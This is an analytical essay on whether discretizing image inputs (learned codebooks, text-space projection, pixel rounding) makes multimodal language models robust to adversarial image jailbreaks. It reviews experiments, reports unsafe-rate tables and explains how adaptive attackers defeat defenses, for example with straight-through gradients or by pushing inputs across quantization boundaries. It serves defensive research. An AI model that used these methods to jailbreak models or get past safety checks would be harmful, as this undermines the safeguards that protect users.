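# Does discretizing model inputs restore robustness against adaptive attackers?

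## How images enter a language model and how attackers use them

A multimodal language model accepts images, and sometimes audio or video, along with text, so a user can upload a photograph and ask about it. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have found that a slightly altered image can get a model to comply with a request it would refuse alongside an ordinary image. One possible explanation is that an image reaches the language model as vectors of real numbers, which an attacker can shift by tiny amounts, whereas text arrives as a sequence of items from a fixed list. If so, a natural remedy is quantization, also called discretization, which replaces each continuous value or vector with the nearest member of a finite set.

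### From pixels to visual tokens

Text is the simpler case. The software around a language model splits a sentence into word pieces and looks up each one in the vocabulary, a table that holds one vector (an embedding) per word piece. The table often has tens of thousands of entries or more, but it is finite. Whatever the user types, the model receives only vectors from that table.

The most common design, called adapter-based, has no such table for images. It puts two components in front of the language model. A vision encoder turns pixels into vectors, and a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can process. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model of this kind, and many later models follow its design.

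The vision encoder, often a version of OpenAI's CLIP, divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all, each 14 by 14 pixels. For each patch, it outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers, according to *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a quantization defense. The encoder also outputs one vector for the whole picture, which most adapter-based models discard.

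The projector comes next. In LLaVA it is a single matrix $W$. If $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's output, the projected vectors are

$$H_v = W Z_v,$$

and each of them has the same length as a word embedding. Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, on 595,000 captioned images, with the encoder and the language model held fixed. They then trained $W$ and the language model together. The projected vectors are the visual tokens. In a LLaVA descendant that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines, the visual tokens stand at the front of the sequence and the embeddings of the user's text follow, and the language model processes the whole row in one pass.

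Despite their name, visual tokens need not match the embedding of any word piece, even though the projector puts them into the same space as word embeddings. They can lie between several of these embeddings or far from all of them. Visual tokens are continuous in the sense that a slight change to a pixel moves them slightly. According to *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), nearly all modern multimodal language models use continuous tokens of this type.

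### Images as codes

Some developers represent images, like text, with a finite set of codes. Their models use a discrete image tokenizer, an encoder followed by a quantizer, to turn a picture into a sequence of these codes. Meta's Chameleon is the best-known example. According to *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), Chameleon's tokenizer turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 codes, each chosen from 8,192 possibilities. The image codes are part of the model's vocabulary of 65,536 entries, so the language model handles them exactly as it handles word pieces. Each code carries 13 bits, so the tokenizer compresses the picture from some 6.3 million bits of raw pixel values to about 13,000.

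Papers on attacks usually call such models early-fusion models. For instance, *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) contrasts adapter-based models with early-fusion ones, which use a single tokenizer for text and images. The term has since broadened. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also applies "early fusion" to training on images and text together from early on, and treats discrete image tokens as a further step. A model described as early-fusion in 2026 may therefore still have continuous visual tokens.

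The quantizer itself is simple. Vector quantization starts from a codebook, a finite list of vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. Given an embedding $z$ from the encoder, the quantizer finds the nearest code and outputs that code in place of $z$:

$$q(z) = e_k, \quad k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert_2.$$

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built this step into a neural network that learns its own codebook, and later image tokenizers descend from their design.

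Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates and the codebook holds three codes, at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). An embedding at (1, 1) is nearest to (0, 0), so the quantizer outputs (0, 0). If someone pushes the embedding to (1.9, 1), the output stays the same. If they push it another 0.2, to (2.1, 1), the nearest code becomes (4, 0) and the output jumps by four units. The embeddings that share a code form that code's cell, and the edge of a cell is a quantization boundary. Here the boundary between the first two codes runs along the line where the first coordinate equals 2.

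A tokenizer can also use several codes for each patch. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues gave a test model one code per patch, from a codebook of 16,384, and it averaged 51.2 on eight image-understanding benchmarks. With eight codes per patch, each from its own codebook of that size, the average rose to 64.0. Zou and colleagues and the Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Next*, both report discrete models that keep up with strong continuous ones. Discrete models had lagged on such tests for years, and many researchers thought the loss was unavoidable. Both teams caught up by letting more detail through the quantizer, which presumably lets more of an attacker's detail through too.

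Text-space projection quantizes visual tokens using the language model's own embedding table as the codebook, instead of learning a separate one. It replaces each visual token with the embedding of a word piece, usually the nearest, so the language model receives only vectors that it could also have received from text. The projector in an adapter-based model moves visual tokens close to word embeddings but does not replace them.

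### Attacks through the image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misbehaves on it. The alteration is called a perturbation, and researchers normally cap its size. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the general form: the attacker submits $x + \delta$ in place of the image $x$, subject to

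$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon.$$

The cap $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With the maximum norm ($p = \infty$), it limits how much any single pixel value may change. A budget of 4/255 lets each of a pixel's three color values rise or fall by at most 4 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, a change people rarely notice. A model that withstands attacks at 4/255 may still fail at 16/255, so a robustness figure should be reported with its budget.

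Digital images are technically discrete, as Zou and colleagues point out. Each color value has 256 possible levels. But at a budget of 4/255, the attacker can pick from up to nine levels for each of the 338,688 color values in a 336-by-336 picture, which is fine enough to treat the image as continuous.

Attackers mostly use gradients to find a good perturbation. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. A single gradient calculation then finds, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss. The attacker's program changes all the pixels slightly in those directions, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats, often for hundreds of rounds. Developers use the same calculation to train models, but they change the model's weights instead of the image. The method requires every step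 from the pixels to the output to be smooth, as it is in an adapter-based model.

Attackers who target language models usually want a jailbreak. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines a jailbreak as an attack meant to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. Jailbreaks are possible because of how developers train these models. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the internet and some of it harmful, and then learns to refuse harmful requests by training on a far smaller set of examples. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) traces jailbreaks to gaps left by this second stage. For instance, its examples don't cover some harmful requests, and for others the training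 to be helpful overrides the training to be harmless.

In the image version, the attacker pairs a harmful written request with a perturbed picture. The model would refuse the request alone, but the perturbation steers it away from refusing. Attackers can also write the forbidden request into the picture as text, or pair a plainly harmful picture with an innocent question. Zhao and colleagues treat harmful pictures as a separate weakness, in which refusal training fails to carry over from text to images. The argument from continuity applies only to perturbations.

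Gradients are much less useful for attacking text. An attacker can't change a token (a word or piece of a word) by a small amount, so they have to swap in other tokens from the vocabulary and test each swap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard method that tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, about 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens. The paper describes gradient attacks on text as unreliable. It also reports that text-only models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which people find by trial and error and other language models can help write.

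How much an attacker can do depends on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. This is realistic for any model with public weights, and researchers also use it as a worst case for other models. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. They must either use many queries to estimate how to change the image, or build the image on another model and hope it also works on the target. Lin, Paren and colleagues note that perturbed images have so far transferred poorly between models. A closed model therefore has some protection from this kind of attack even without quantization.

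### Static and adaptive tests

For image classifiers, researchers measure a defense by robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack. For language models, they often use the unsafe rate, the share of test prompts that produce a harmful response. Both figures depend on which attack the researchers use.

A static evaluation uses attacks not adjusted to the defense, such as a fixed set of old jailbreak images or an attack program written for undefended models. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense and targets the whole defended system. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. On Qwen3-4B, the best static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7%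 of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for attacks revised in response to observed outcomes.

Nasr and colleagues found a wider gap between static and adaptive attacks. They took 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. One defense, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, held a standard set of attacks to about 1% success, but the adapted attack succeeded over 95% of the time. These defenses were for text prompts, so the figures do not carry over to quantizers, but they show that a defense can stop nearly all of a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an adapted one.

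Security researchers judge a defense by how well it withstands adaptive attackers because the defender has to settle on a design and release it first, and the attacker can then study it. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system. Machine learning researchers have had to relearn this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defenses that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

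An attacker with access to every weight of a quantized model may still use an attack designed for continuous models, so white-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. The nearest-code lookup has no real gradient, as van den Oord and colleagues noted when they trained through it, so such an attack may stall and make the defense look strong. An attacker who knows about the lookup can use a substitute gradient or a search that needs no gradients.

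An adaptive test can also show that a defense can fail, but not that it will always hold. A failed attack shows only that one attempt did not work, though it is stronger evidence when the attempt was serious. Researchers disagree somewhat about defenses that only make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues see no real security in a defense that can be overcome with a day on a cluster of GPUs. Vassilev and colleagues are more open to defenses that make attacks too difficult for would-be attackers.

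For multimodal models, the question is whether an attacker who designs the attack around the quantizer succeeds less often than one attacking continuous visual tokens. This question applies both to models that turn images into learned codes and to models that replace visual tokens with word embeddings.

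## Where the claim comes from and the experiments behind it

The case for turning images into codes or word embeddings rests on two claims. The optimization claim is that continuous inputs are vulnerable because attackers can use gradients to adjust them. The distribution claim is that visual tokens fall outside the region of vectors that safety training covered, so a model may fail to refuse a harmful request that comes with an image, even an unaltered one.

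Papers often make both claims and use the word "continuous" for both. But continuous visual tokens can lie among the word embeddings, and discrete codes from a learned codebook can lie far from all of them. The claims also call for different remedies. If gradients are the problem, any codebook might help, provided attackers can't work around the lookup. If the tokens' distance from the word embeddings is the problem, the codebook has to be the language model's own vocabulary, or the tokens could stay continuous and move closer to it. Only the distribution claim predicts that the change will make a model safer on ordinary images.

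Peláez-González and colleagues make a similar distinction for jailbreaks in general, between mismatched generalization, where safety training never covered a kind of input, and lack of robustness, where training covered it too thinly to withstand adversarial perturbations. Fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other.

### Gradients and the cost of searching

The optimization claim goes back to two papers from June 2023. In one of them, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tested attacks on text. They let two existing attack programs alter up to 30 tokens of a conversation and counted an attack as successful if the chatbot's reply contained a chosen toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training, the better program succeeded at most 8% of the time.

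That low figure could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the programs were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They searched by brute force for strings that made the model produce a rare word, then tested whether the attack programs could find any string that did the same. Although every case had a solution, the better program solved only 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens.

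Images were much easier to attack than text. Carlini and colleagues started from a random picture and followed the gradient from the model's output back to the pixels, for at most 500 steps and with no practical limit on the perturbation. They attacked four open models that accept images, LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, and succeeded every time. They describe adversarial images as "orders of magnitude simpler to create" than adversarial text, because the attacker doesn't have to work with discrete tokens. But continuity can't fully explain how vulnerable these models were. All four took continuous images, yet LLaVA needed an average distortion of 0.86, against 2.51 to 3.91 for the others.

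In the second paper, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of attack directly. They optimized one image to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. The same image also got the model to comply with many other harmful requests, including some for instructions to commit violent crimes. For the text attack, they replaced the 32 visual tokens with 32 text tokens and searched for ones that served the same goal. The search took about 12 times as much computation and was still less effective than an image attack that could change each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range.

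The jailbreak results were more mixed. On 40 handwritten requests, the adversarial text was better than the 16/255 image at drawing out disinformation (68.9% against 58.9%) but far worse on violence and crime (24.0% against 80.0%). On a benchmark of 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, the text and the 16/255 image produced toxic output about equally often (54.8% and 53.6%), compared with 34.8% for an ordinary image. An image with no limit on its perturbation reached 66.0%.

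The number of possible inputs also confounds the comparison between images and text, as Qi and colleagues partly acknowledge by blaming both the continuity and the high dimensionality of images. By their count, a 224 by 224 pixel image can take about $10^{362507}$ forms, while 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow only $10^{128}$ combinations. An attacker with so many more options might do better even if the options were discrete. Quantization reduces the number of options but leaves plenty. By the same arithmetic, a tokenizer like Chameleon's, with 1,024 codes chosen from 8,192, allows about $10^{4007}$ sequences, though an attacker with a small pixel budget could reach only some of them.

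Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also get harmful output from models with safety training. They reasoned that image attacks had already shown that some input vectors produce such output, and that the text attacks then available couldn't find solutions known to exist. Qi and colleagues said that better discrete search might narrow the gap. Neither paper argued that discrete inputs are safe, and other researchers soon published text strings that jailbreak many models. The optimization claim therefore began as an observation about how hard the search was in 2023. It carries over to quantized images only if the quantizer also makes the search hard, rather than merely hiding the gradient from attackers who could supply a substitute.

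### Tokens outside the text region

*ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, October 2024) sets out the distribution claim to motivate its defense, which checks images and replies for harm and rewrites the replies it flags. The paper argues that developers do most safety training on text, so the language model learns to refuse in response to word embeddings. Visual tokens often lie away from all word embeddings, and the paper calls them outliers that bypass this learned refusal.

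Ding and colleagues tested this by performing text-space projection on models that had not been trained for it. Let $v$ be a visual token and $e_1, \dots, e_V$ the embeddings in the vocabulary. They replaced $v$ with $e_k$, where

$$k = \arg\max_j \frac{v \cdot e_j}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

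They ran the test on four models and two sets of harmful questions. SPA-VL Harm has 265 questions with images. VLSafe pairs malicious written questions with harmless pictures, and Ding and colleagues drew 100 of its pairs at random. Another language model judged whether each reply was unsafe. The unsafe rates, in percent, were:

| Model | SPA-VL Harm, original | SPA-VL Harm, mapped | VLSafe, original | VLSafe, mapped |
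|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04 | 39.25 | 78 | 40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75 | 24.91 | 61 | 41 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.79 | 35.09 | 77 | 47 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55 | 21.51 | 15 | 7 |

The rate of unsafe replies fell in all eight comparisons. The drops were modest on SPA-VL Harm, where LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 122 unsafe replies to 104. They were much larger on VLSafe, up to 38 percentage points.

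The paper also shows some of the word strings that replaced the images, which are mostly gibberish with a few recognizable words. The string for a picture of someone dressed as Batman hitting another man repeats "Trump" and "Bat" many times and includes "art", "handler" and fragments of Russian and Czech. The string for a photograph of knives repeats "weapons", with "Gun" and "black" nearby. Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the nearest embedding by Euclidean distance. The unsafe rate fell by a similar amount, about 8 points, but the words were less related to the picture.

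With the Euclidean version, they found an average distance from visual tokens to the nearest word embedding of 38.04 for one image and 50.41 for another. They take this as a sign that visual tokens are far from text, but it is hard to tell how far without the usual distance between two word embeddings for comparison.

They think the mapping turns an offensive image into harmful words, and the language model refuses because it can already handle such words. They conclude that continuous visual tokens are the main cause of safety failures in these models.

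### What the mapping experiment leaves open

"Primary" is too strong a word for these results. On SPA-VL Harm, 61% to 85% of the original unsafe rate remained after the mapping, depending on the model. Something else must account for most of the unsafe replies there, unless the mapping removes the cause poorly.

The proposed mechanism also fits VLSafe badly. VLSafe's pictures are harmless, so there are no offensive images to turn into harmful words, yet the unsafe rate fell furthest there. The printed examples don't help settle this. The written question in each is plainly harmful by itself, so a model could refuse on that basis even if it ignored the garbled words.

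Lost image content is another possible explanation, especially on SPA-VL Harm, where some questions ask about the picture. A model that can no longer make out the picture may give a vague or confused reply, which counts the same as a firm refusal in the unsafe rate. Ding and colleagues measured usefulness on six standard benchmarks and with GPT-4 as a judge, but only for the finished ETA defense, which leaves the visual tokens continuous. They report no usefulness score under the mapping, so a model that couldn't see the image at all could have produced the same results.

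Ding and colleagues also left out a simple control. They could have replaced each visual token with a random word embedding, or with the embedding of one neutral word repeated throughout. If random words had lowered the unsafe rate as much as the nearest words did, the drop would not have come from translating the image into text.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, ran controls of this kind on the images themselves. They gave three models the full VLSafe questions with the original picture, with a blank picture, and with a picture they had tried to make meaningless by adding random noise. They then removed the picture and supplied either a caption or nothing in its place. The unsafe rates, in percent, were:

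| Input with the question | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 |
| Blank picture | 56.87 | 38.51 | 52.36 |
| Noisy picture | 57.21 | 32.88 | 55.29 |
| Caption only | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
| Nothing | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 |

A blank picture weakened refusals nearly as much as a real one, and more on the 13B model. This supports the distribution claim, because it means losing the picture's content can't explain why ETA's mapping made the models safer on VLSafe. The mere presence of visual tokens seems to matter, and the mapping removes them.

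But the same table also counts against a simple version of the claim, that the location of individual tokens is the main problem. If it were, moving every token onto a word embedding should have brought the rate of unsafe replies close to the text-only rate. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies 1.91% of the time when given the question alone. Under ETA's mapping, it received only word embeddings and still gave unsafe replies to 40% of the VLSafe questions. The two teams used different judges, and ETA's sample was small, but the gap is very large.

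One likely reason it didn't is that safety training uses readable sentences. Hundreds of garbled word pieces in a row are unlike anything in that training, even though each piece is in the vocabulary. The captions in the table fit this explanation, since they were readable text and left LLaVA-1.5-7B at 5.52%.

All of this concerns ordinary images. The largest gap in the evidence for the optimization claim is that nobody optimized an image against the mapping. Ding and colleagues didn't report results for the mapping on adversarial images, although they used some to test ETA itself.

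Testing ETA on ready-made adversarial images would have revealed little about its robustness to adaptive attackers. Qi and colleagues passed their adversarial images through DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to clean it up. For the image made with no limit on pixel changes, the rate of toxic output fell from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, slightly below the rate for an ordinary picture. They had not designed the image to withstand DiffPure, so even a fragile defense could have disrupted it. An attacker who knew about ETA's mapping could look for pixel changes that push visual tokens across boundaries and onto chosen words. The experiment does not show whether this would work or how large the changes would need to be.

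### Captions and weighted averages

Describing an image is the most direct of the gentler ways to move it towards text. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, propose ECSO, a defense that needs no extra training. The model answers as usual, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model writes a caption of the image tailored to the user's question, then answers again from the question and the caption, without the image.

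Gou and colleagues had seen the same pattern on VLSafe that Liu, Shang and colleagues later measured. Four of their five models gave harmless replies only about 20% of the time with images, and all five reached nearly 100% without them. They suggest that a distribution shift caused this. On MM-SafetyBench, where the pictures carry most of the harmful content, ECSO raised the share of harmless replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 31.7% to 90.3% for pictures of written text. Part of that gain came from the prompt, which tells the model to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" way. Replies were harmless more often with ECSO than when the same requests were given in plain text without that instruction, which averaged 81.9%.

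A caption is discrete and readable, so it should satisfy the distribution claim better than a string of garbled words. It may also lose information from the picture, as Gou and colleagues acknowledge. ECSO limits this loss by captioning only when the model has flagged its first answer. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks therefore barely change, but they are weak evidence of how well the model would do if it always worked from captions. Text-space projection can't limit the loss this way, because it replaces the visual tokens of every image.

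Ding and colleagues tested ECSO on one of Qi and colleagues' adversarial images, together with a written suffix that told the model to open with an enthusiastic agreement. ECSO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate only from 97.5% to 95%. Its self-check doesn't seem to have caused the failure. When Ding and colleagues kept the check but replaced the captioning step with ETA's correction, the rate fell to 25%, so the check must have flagged most of the unsafe answers. With ECSO's captioning step, the model produced unsafe answers again even without the image. The suffix was still in the question, and it also works on requests that never had an image. This result shows the limit of any defense that only converts images to text, but it is weak evidence about perturbed images because the suffix could have caused most of the unsafe answers.

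Another option is to build the visual tokens out of word embeddings from the start. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, replace the projector with a component that computes a weight for every entry in the vocabulary and outputs the weighted average. Leaving out some normalization steps, for an encoder output $f$ this is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2 W_1 f), \qquad v = \sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j \, e_j.$$

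The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so the visual token $v$ always lies between word embeddings, in their convex hull. Suppose again that the vectors have two coordinates and the word embeddings are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give a token at (1, 1). Text-space projection would move that token to (0, 0), while AlignVLM leaves it where it is. If a small change to the image shifts the weights to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the token moves smoothly to (1.2, 1).

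AlignVLM can test the two claims separately because its visual tokens stay within the region that the word embeddings enclose, yet an attacker can still follow gradients from the output to the pixels. If the distribution claim is right, such a model should refuse ordinary harmful requests more reliably than a LLaVA-style model, and if the optimization claim is right, it should be just as easy to attack. Masry and colleagues designed it for reading documents, not as a defense. They report that it tolerates noise better, but random noise is a much weaker test than an attacker.

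Their results suggest that staying inside the text region need not make a model less useful. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.88 on document benchmarks, compared with 60.26 for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained on the same instruction data. However, they trained the language model together with the new component, whereas Ding and colleagues applied their mapping to models that were already trained. Being inside the hull is also a loose condition, because the average of many word embeddings can be far from each of them, at a point that no text would produce. *LangBridge* (2025) similarly learns to combine language vectors into visual tokens.

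### Explanations that do not blame continuity

Several teams accept that images weaken safety training but locate the problem deeper in the model. Liu, Shang and colleagues looked at hidden states, the vectors that a model computes internally as it processes its input. They found that those for inputs with an image form a separate cluster from those for text alone, even when the image is blank. They then tried to undo the shift. If $h_o$ is the hidden state for a question with its image, $h_c$ the state for the same question with a meaningless image, and $h_t$ the state for the question alone, the corrected state is

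$$h^* = h_o + \alpha \, (h_t - h_c),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The difference in brackets estimates what the mere presence of an image does, and adding it should cancel that effect while keeping what the image shows.

A correction computed separately for each question cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%. The model's score fell from 79.2 to 77.3 on a general benchmark of image questions and from 68.0 to 66.1 on science questions. The drop in unsafe replies is the best evidence against continuity as their cause when the images are ordinary, because the correction brought the model close to its text-only rate while leaving the visual tokens continuous. ETA's mapping discretized every token and restored much less safety. The correction's success is compatible with the broader distribution claim that images push the model's internal states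 away from those that safety training shaped. As with the mapping, the result does not show how the method would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

*VLM-Guard* (2025) gives a related explanation. A language model's hidden states for harmful and harmless questions form fairly distinct groups, and adding a blank image makes the groups less distinct. On 100 harmful requests, a blank image raised the share that LLaVA failed to refuse from 15% to 34%. Adjusting the hidden states using the direction that separates the two groups in text lowered this share to 6%.

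Others blame the projector for not mapping a picture's harmful content to where the language model would recognize it. *SafePTR* (2025) traces jailbreaks to a small fraction of tokens whose meaning differs from that of safety-aligned tokens, and finds that a few early and middle layers are especially vulnerable. In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared visual tokens with the embeddings of words for dangerous things, such as "violence". The visual tokens were less similar to those words when a jailbreak succeeded than when the model refused, and the difference grew in later layers.

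Wang and colleagues' remedy resembles text-space projection. They find the visual tokens most similar to the risk words and add a little of the matching word embeddings to them. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, this reduced the attack success rate from 73.2% to zero for pictures containing written requests for illegal activity, and from 70.5% to 12.8% for requests to write malware. On Qwen2-VL, altering 0.5% to 1% of the visual tokens was enough. Altering more improved safety little further and made the model worse at perceiving images. This suggests that replacing every visual token may also harm perception, though replacing a token is a different operation from adding to it.

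*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses a projection, but onto safety-related directions rather than words. Its tests include images made with gradients, which ETA's test of the mapping did not. No 2026 study appears to test text-space projection itself as a defense, either on ordinary harmful requests or against an attacker who knows about it. ETA's 2024 mapping experiment is still the main direct evidence for the idea.

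## What rounding can and cannot guarantee

A quantizer can only stop attacks that don't cross its boundaries, so some of its limits follow from geometry. The easiest case to analyze is a quantizer that rounds each pixel value separately, with no encoder in front of it.

### Cells and boundaries

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a quantizer divides this range into ten cells of width 0.1. It replaces each value with the midpoint of its cell, so values between 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.55 and values between 0.6 and 0.7 become 0.65. The attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

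A pixel at 0.55 is 0.05 from either edge of its cell, which is farther than the attacker can move it, so the quantizer erases any change they make. A pixel at 0.59 is only 0.01 from the upper edge. If the attacker pushes it to 0.601, the quantizer's output jumps from 0.55 to 0.65. That jump is about nine times as large as the change to the pixel and more than three times the attacker's budget.

An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can flip any pixel that lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary. If values are spread evenly, the share of such pixels in a cell of width $w$ with a neighbor on each side is

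$$\min\left(1, \frac{2\epsilon}{w}\right).$$

With a budget of 8/255 and ten levels, an attacker can push about 63% of the values in an interior cell across a boundary. The share for the whole range is 56%, because the two end cells have only one boundary each. With sixteen levels, every value in an interior cell is within 0.03125 of a boundary, slightly less than the budget, so the attacker can flip every pixel there. With two levels and a single threshold at 0.5, the attacker can flip only about 6% of pixels, but each flip switches a pixel between black and white.

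Coarser rounding lets the attacker change fewer pixels but makes each change bigger, and the two effects cancel out when pixel values are evenly spread. In the ten-level example, an attacker trying to brighten pixels can push about 31% of them over the next boundary. Each of those rises by 0.1, so the average rise is 0.031, the same as without rounding. Rounding helps on average only if pixel values cluster away from the boundaries, or if the model tolerates a few large changes better than many small ones.

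### Digits and photographs

MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, is a favorable case for rounding because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. A pixel at 0.05 would have to change by 0.45 to cross a threshold at 0.5. Rounding to two levels also leaves the digits legible, so it reduces accuracy only slightly.

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared MNIST with four harder datasets, using an attack built to get past the rounding. On MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.3, two-level rounding raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 0% to 75.4%. Retraining on rounded images raised it to 80.9%.

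They got much weaker results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, even with a budget of only 2/255. All figures are percentages:

| Levels per color | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy, retrained | Robust accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.3 | 18.1 | 80.4 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 83.7 | 9.1 | 92.3 | 28.1 |
| 16 | 92.7 | 6.7 | 94.2 | 13.8 |
| 32 | 94.4 | 4.5 | 94.8 | 6.1 |
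| 256 (no rounding) | 95.0 | 4.2 | – | – |

The best robust accuracy, 46.4%, came with a loss of nearly 15 points of ordinary accuracy. A network without rounding, trained on adversarial examples, reached 45.5% robust accuracy against an attack budget four times as large, and its ordinary accuracy was 87.3%. Adding rounding with 8 or more levels changed that network's robust accuracy by less than two points, while rounding to two levels lowered it.

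The two-level row also shows that an attacker may need to flip only a few values. If the colors were evenly spread, a budget of 2/255 would let the attacker push only about 48 of an image's 3,072 color values across the threshold. Yet the attack cut the retrained network's accuracy from 80% to 46%.

Evenly spaced levels are not fitted to how colors are distributed, so Chen and colleagues also built codebooks from the data. One method picks the most common color in the training images, removes all colors close to it, and repeats. With 300 colors chosen this way, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 7.6% robust accuracy, and 20.5% after retraining. A standard clustering method did no better.

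They explain the failure with a toy example. Each image is a single pixel, and the range from 0 to 1 is divided into many narrow intervals that alternate between two classes. A quantizer with few codes maps intervals from both classes to the same code, so no classifier can separate them. A quantizer with enough codes to keep the classes apart has cells so narrow that an attacker can easily move an input from one to the next. Useful codes must be far apart and preserve the information the classifier needs, which seems to be impossible for photographs.

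The same paper contains a proof that rounding helps when an image's colors do cluster. Let $\nu$ be the largest error in the codebook's estimate of the true cluster centers. If those centers are more than $16\nu$ apart and the colors stay close to them, rounding reduces any attack with a budget of up to $5\nu$ to a shift of at most $\nu$ in the codes. The classifier still has to withstand this smaller shift, so rounding multiplies the robustness the classifier already has.

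Chen and colleagues also give a test for individual images. If $c^*$ is the code nearest to a pixel $x$, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can move the pixel only to codes $c$ for which

$$\lVert x - c \rVert < \lVert x - c^* \rVert + 2\epsilon.$$

Rounding limits the attacker to a finite list of possible images. If the classifier labels all of them correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. At a budget of 0.1, this test certified 96.43% of 10,000 MNIST digits, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method cited in the paper. At 0.3, it certified only 4.31%, mainly because the lists became too long to check. 95.67% of the digits had more than $2^{25}$ possible images, and the test found an error for only 0.02% of all the digits.

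The same count shows why photographs are harder to protect. In the median MNIST image, 47 of the 784 pixels could change cells. For the median CIFAR-10 image and a codebook of 300 colors, the paper estimates about $300^{276}$ possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues argue that some of these outcomes very likely fool the classifier, because almost every input to an ordinary network has misclassified images close to it. This isn't a proof, but their attack results agree with it. They expect the argument to extend to quantizers that work on patches, as image tokenizers do, and to thermometer encoding, which also rounds pixels.

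### Searching without a true gradient

The quantizer's true gradient is zero inside a cell, but the boundary remains, and the attacker only needs another way to find which direction to push the input.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, faced the same problem when training networks whose units output only 0 or 1. One of their solutions was the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient past the step that blocks it. For a quantizer $Q$, programmers often write it as

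$$y = x + \mathrm{sg}[Q(x) - x],$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the program to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. Going forwards, the two $x$ terms cancel and $y$ equals $Q(x)$, so the model receives the truly quantized value. Going backwards, the bracket contributes nothing and the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is 1, as if the quantizer were the identity function.

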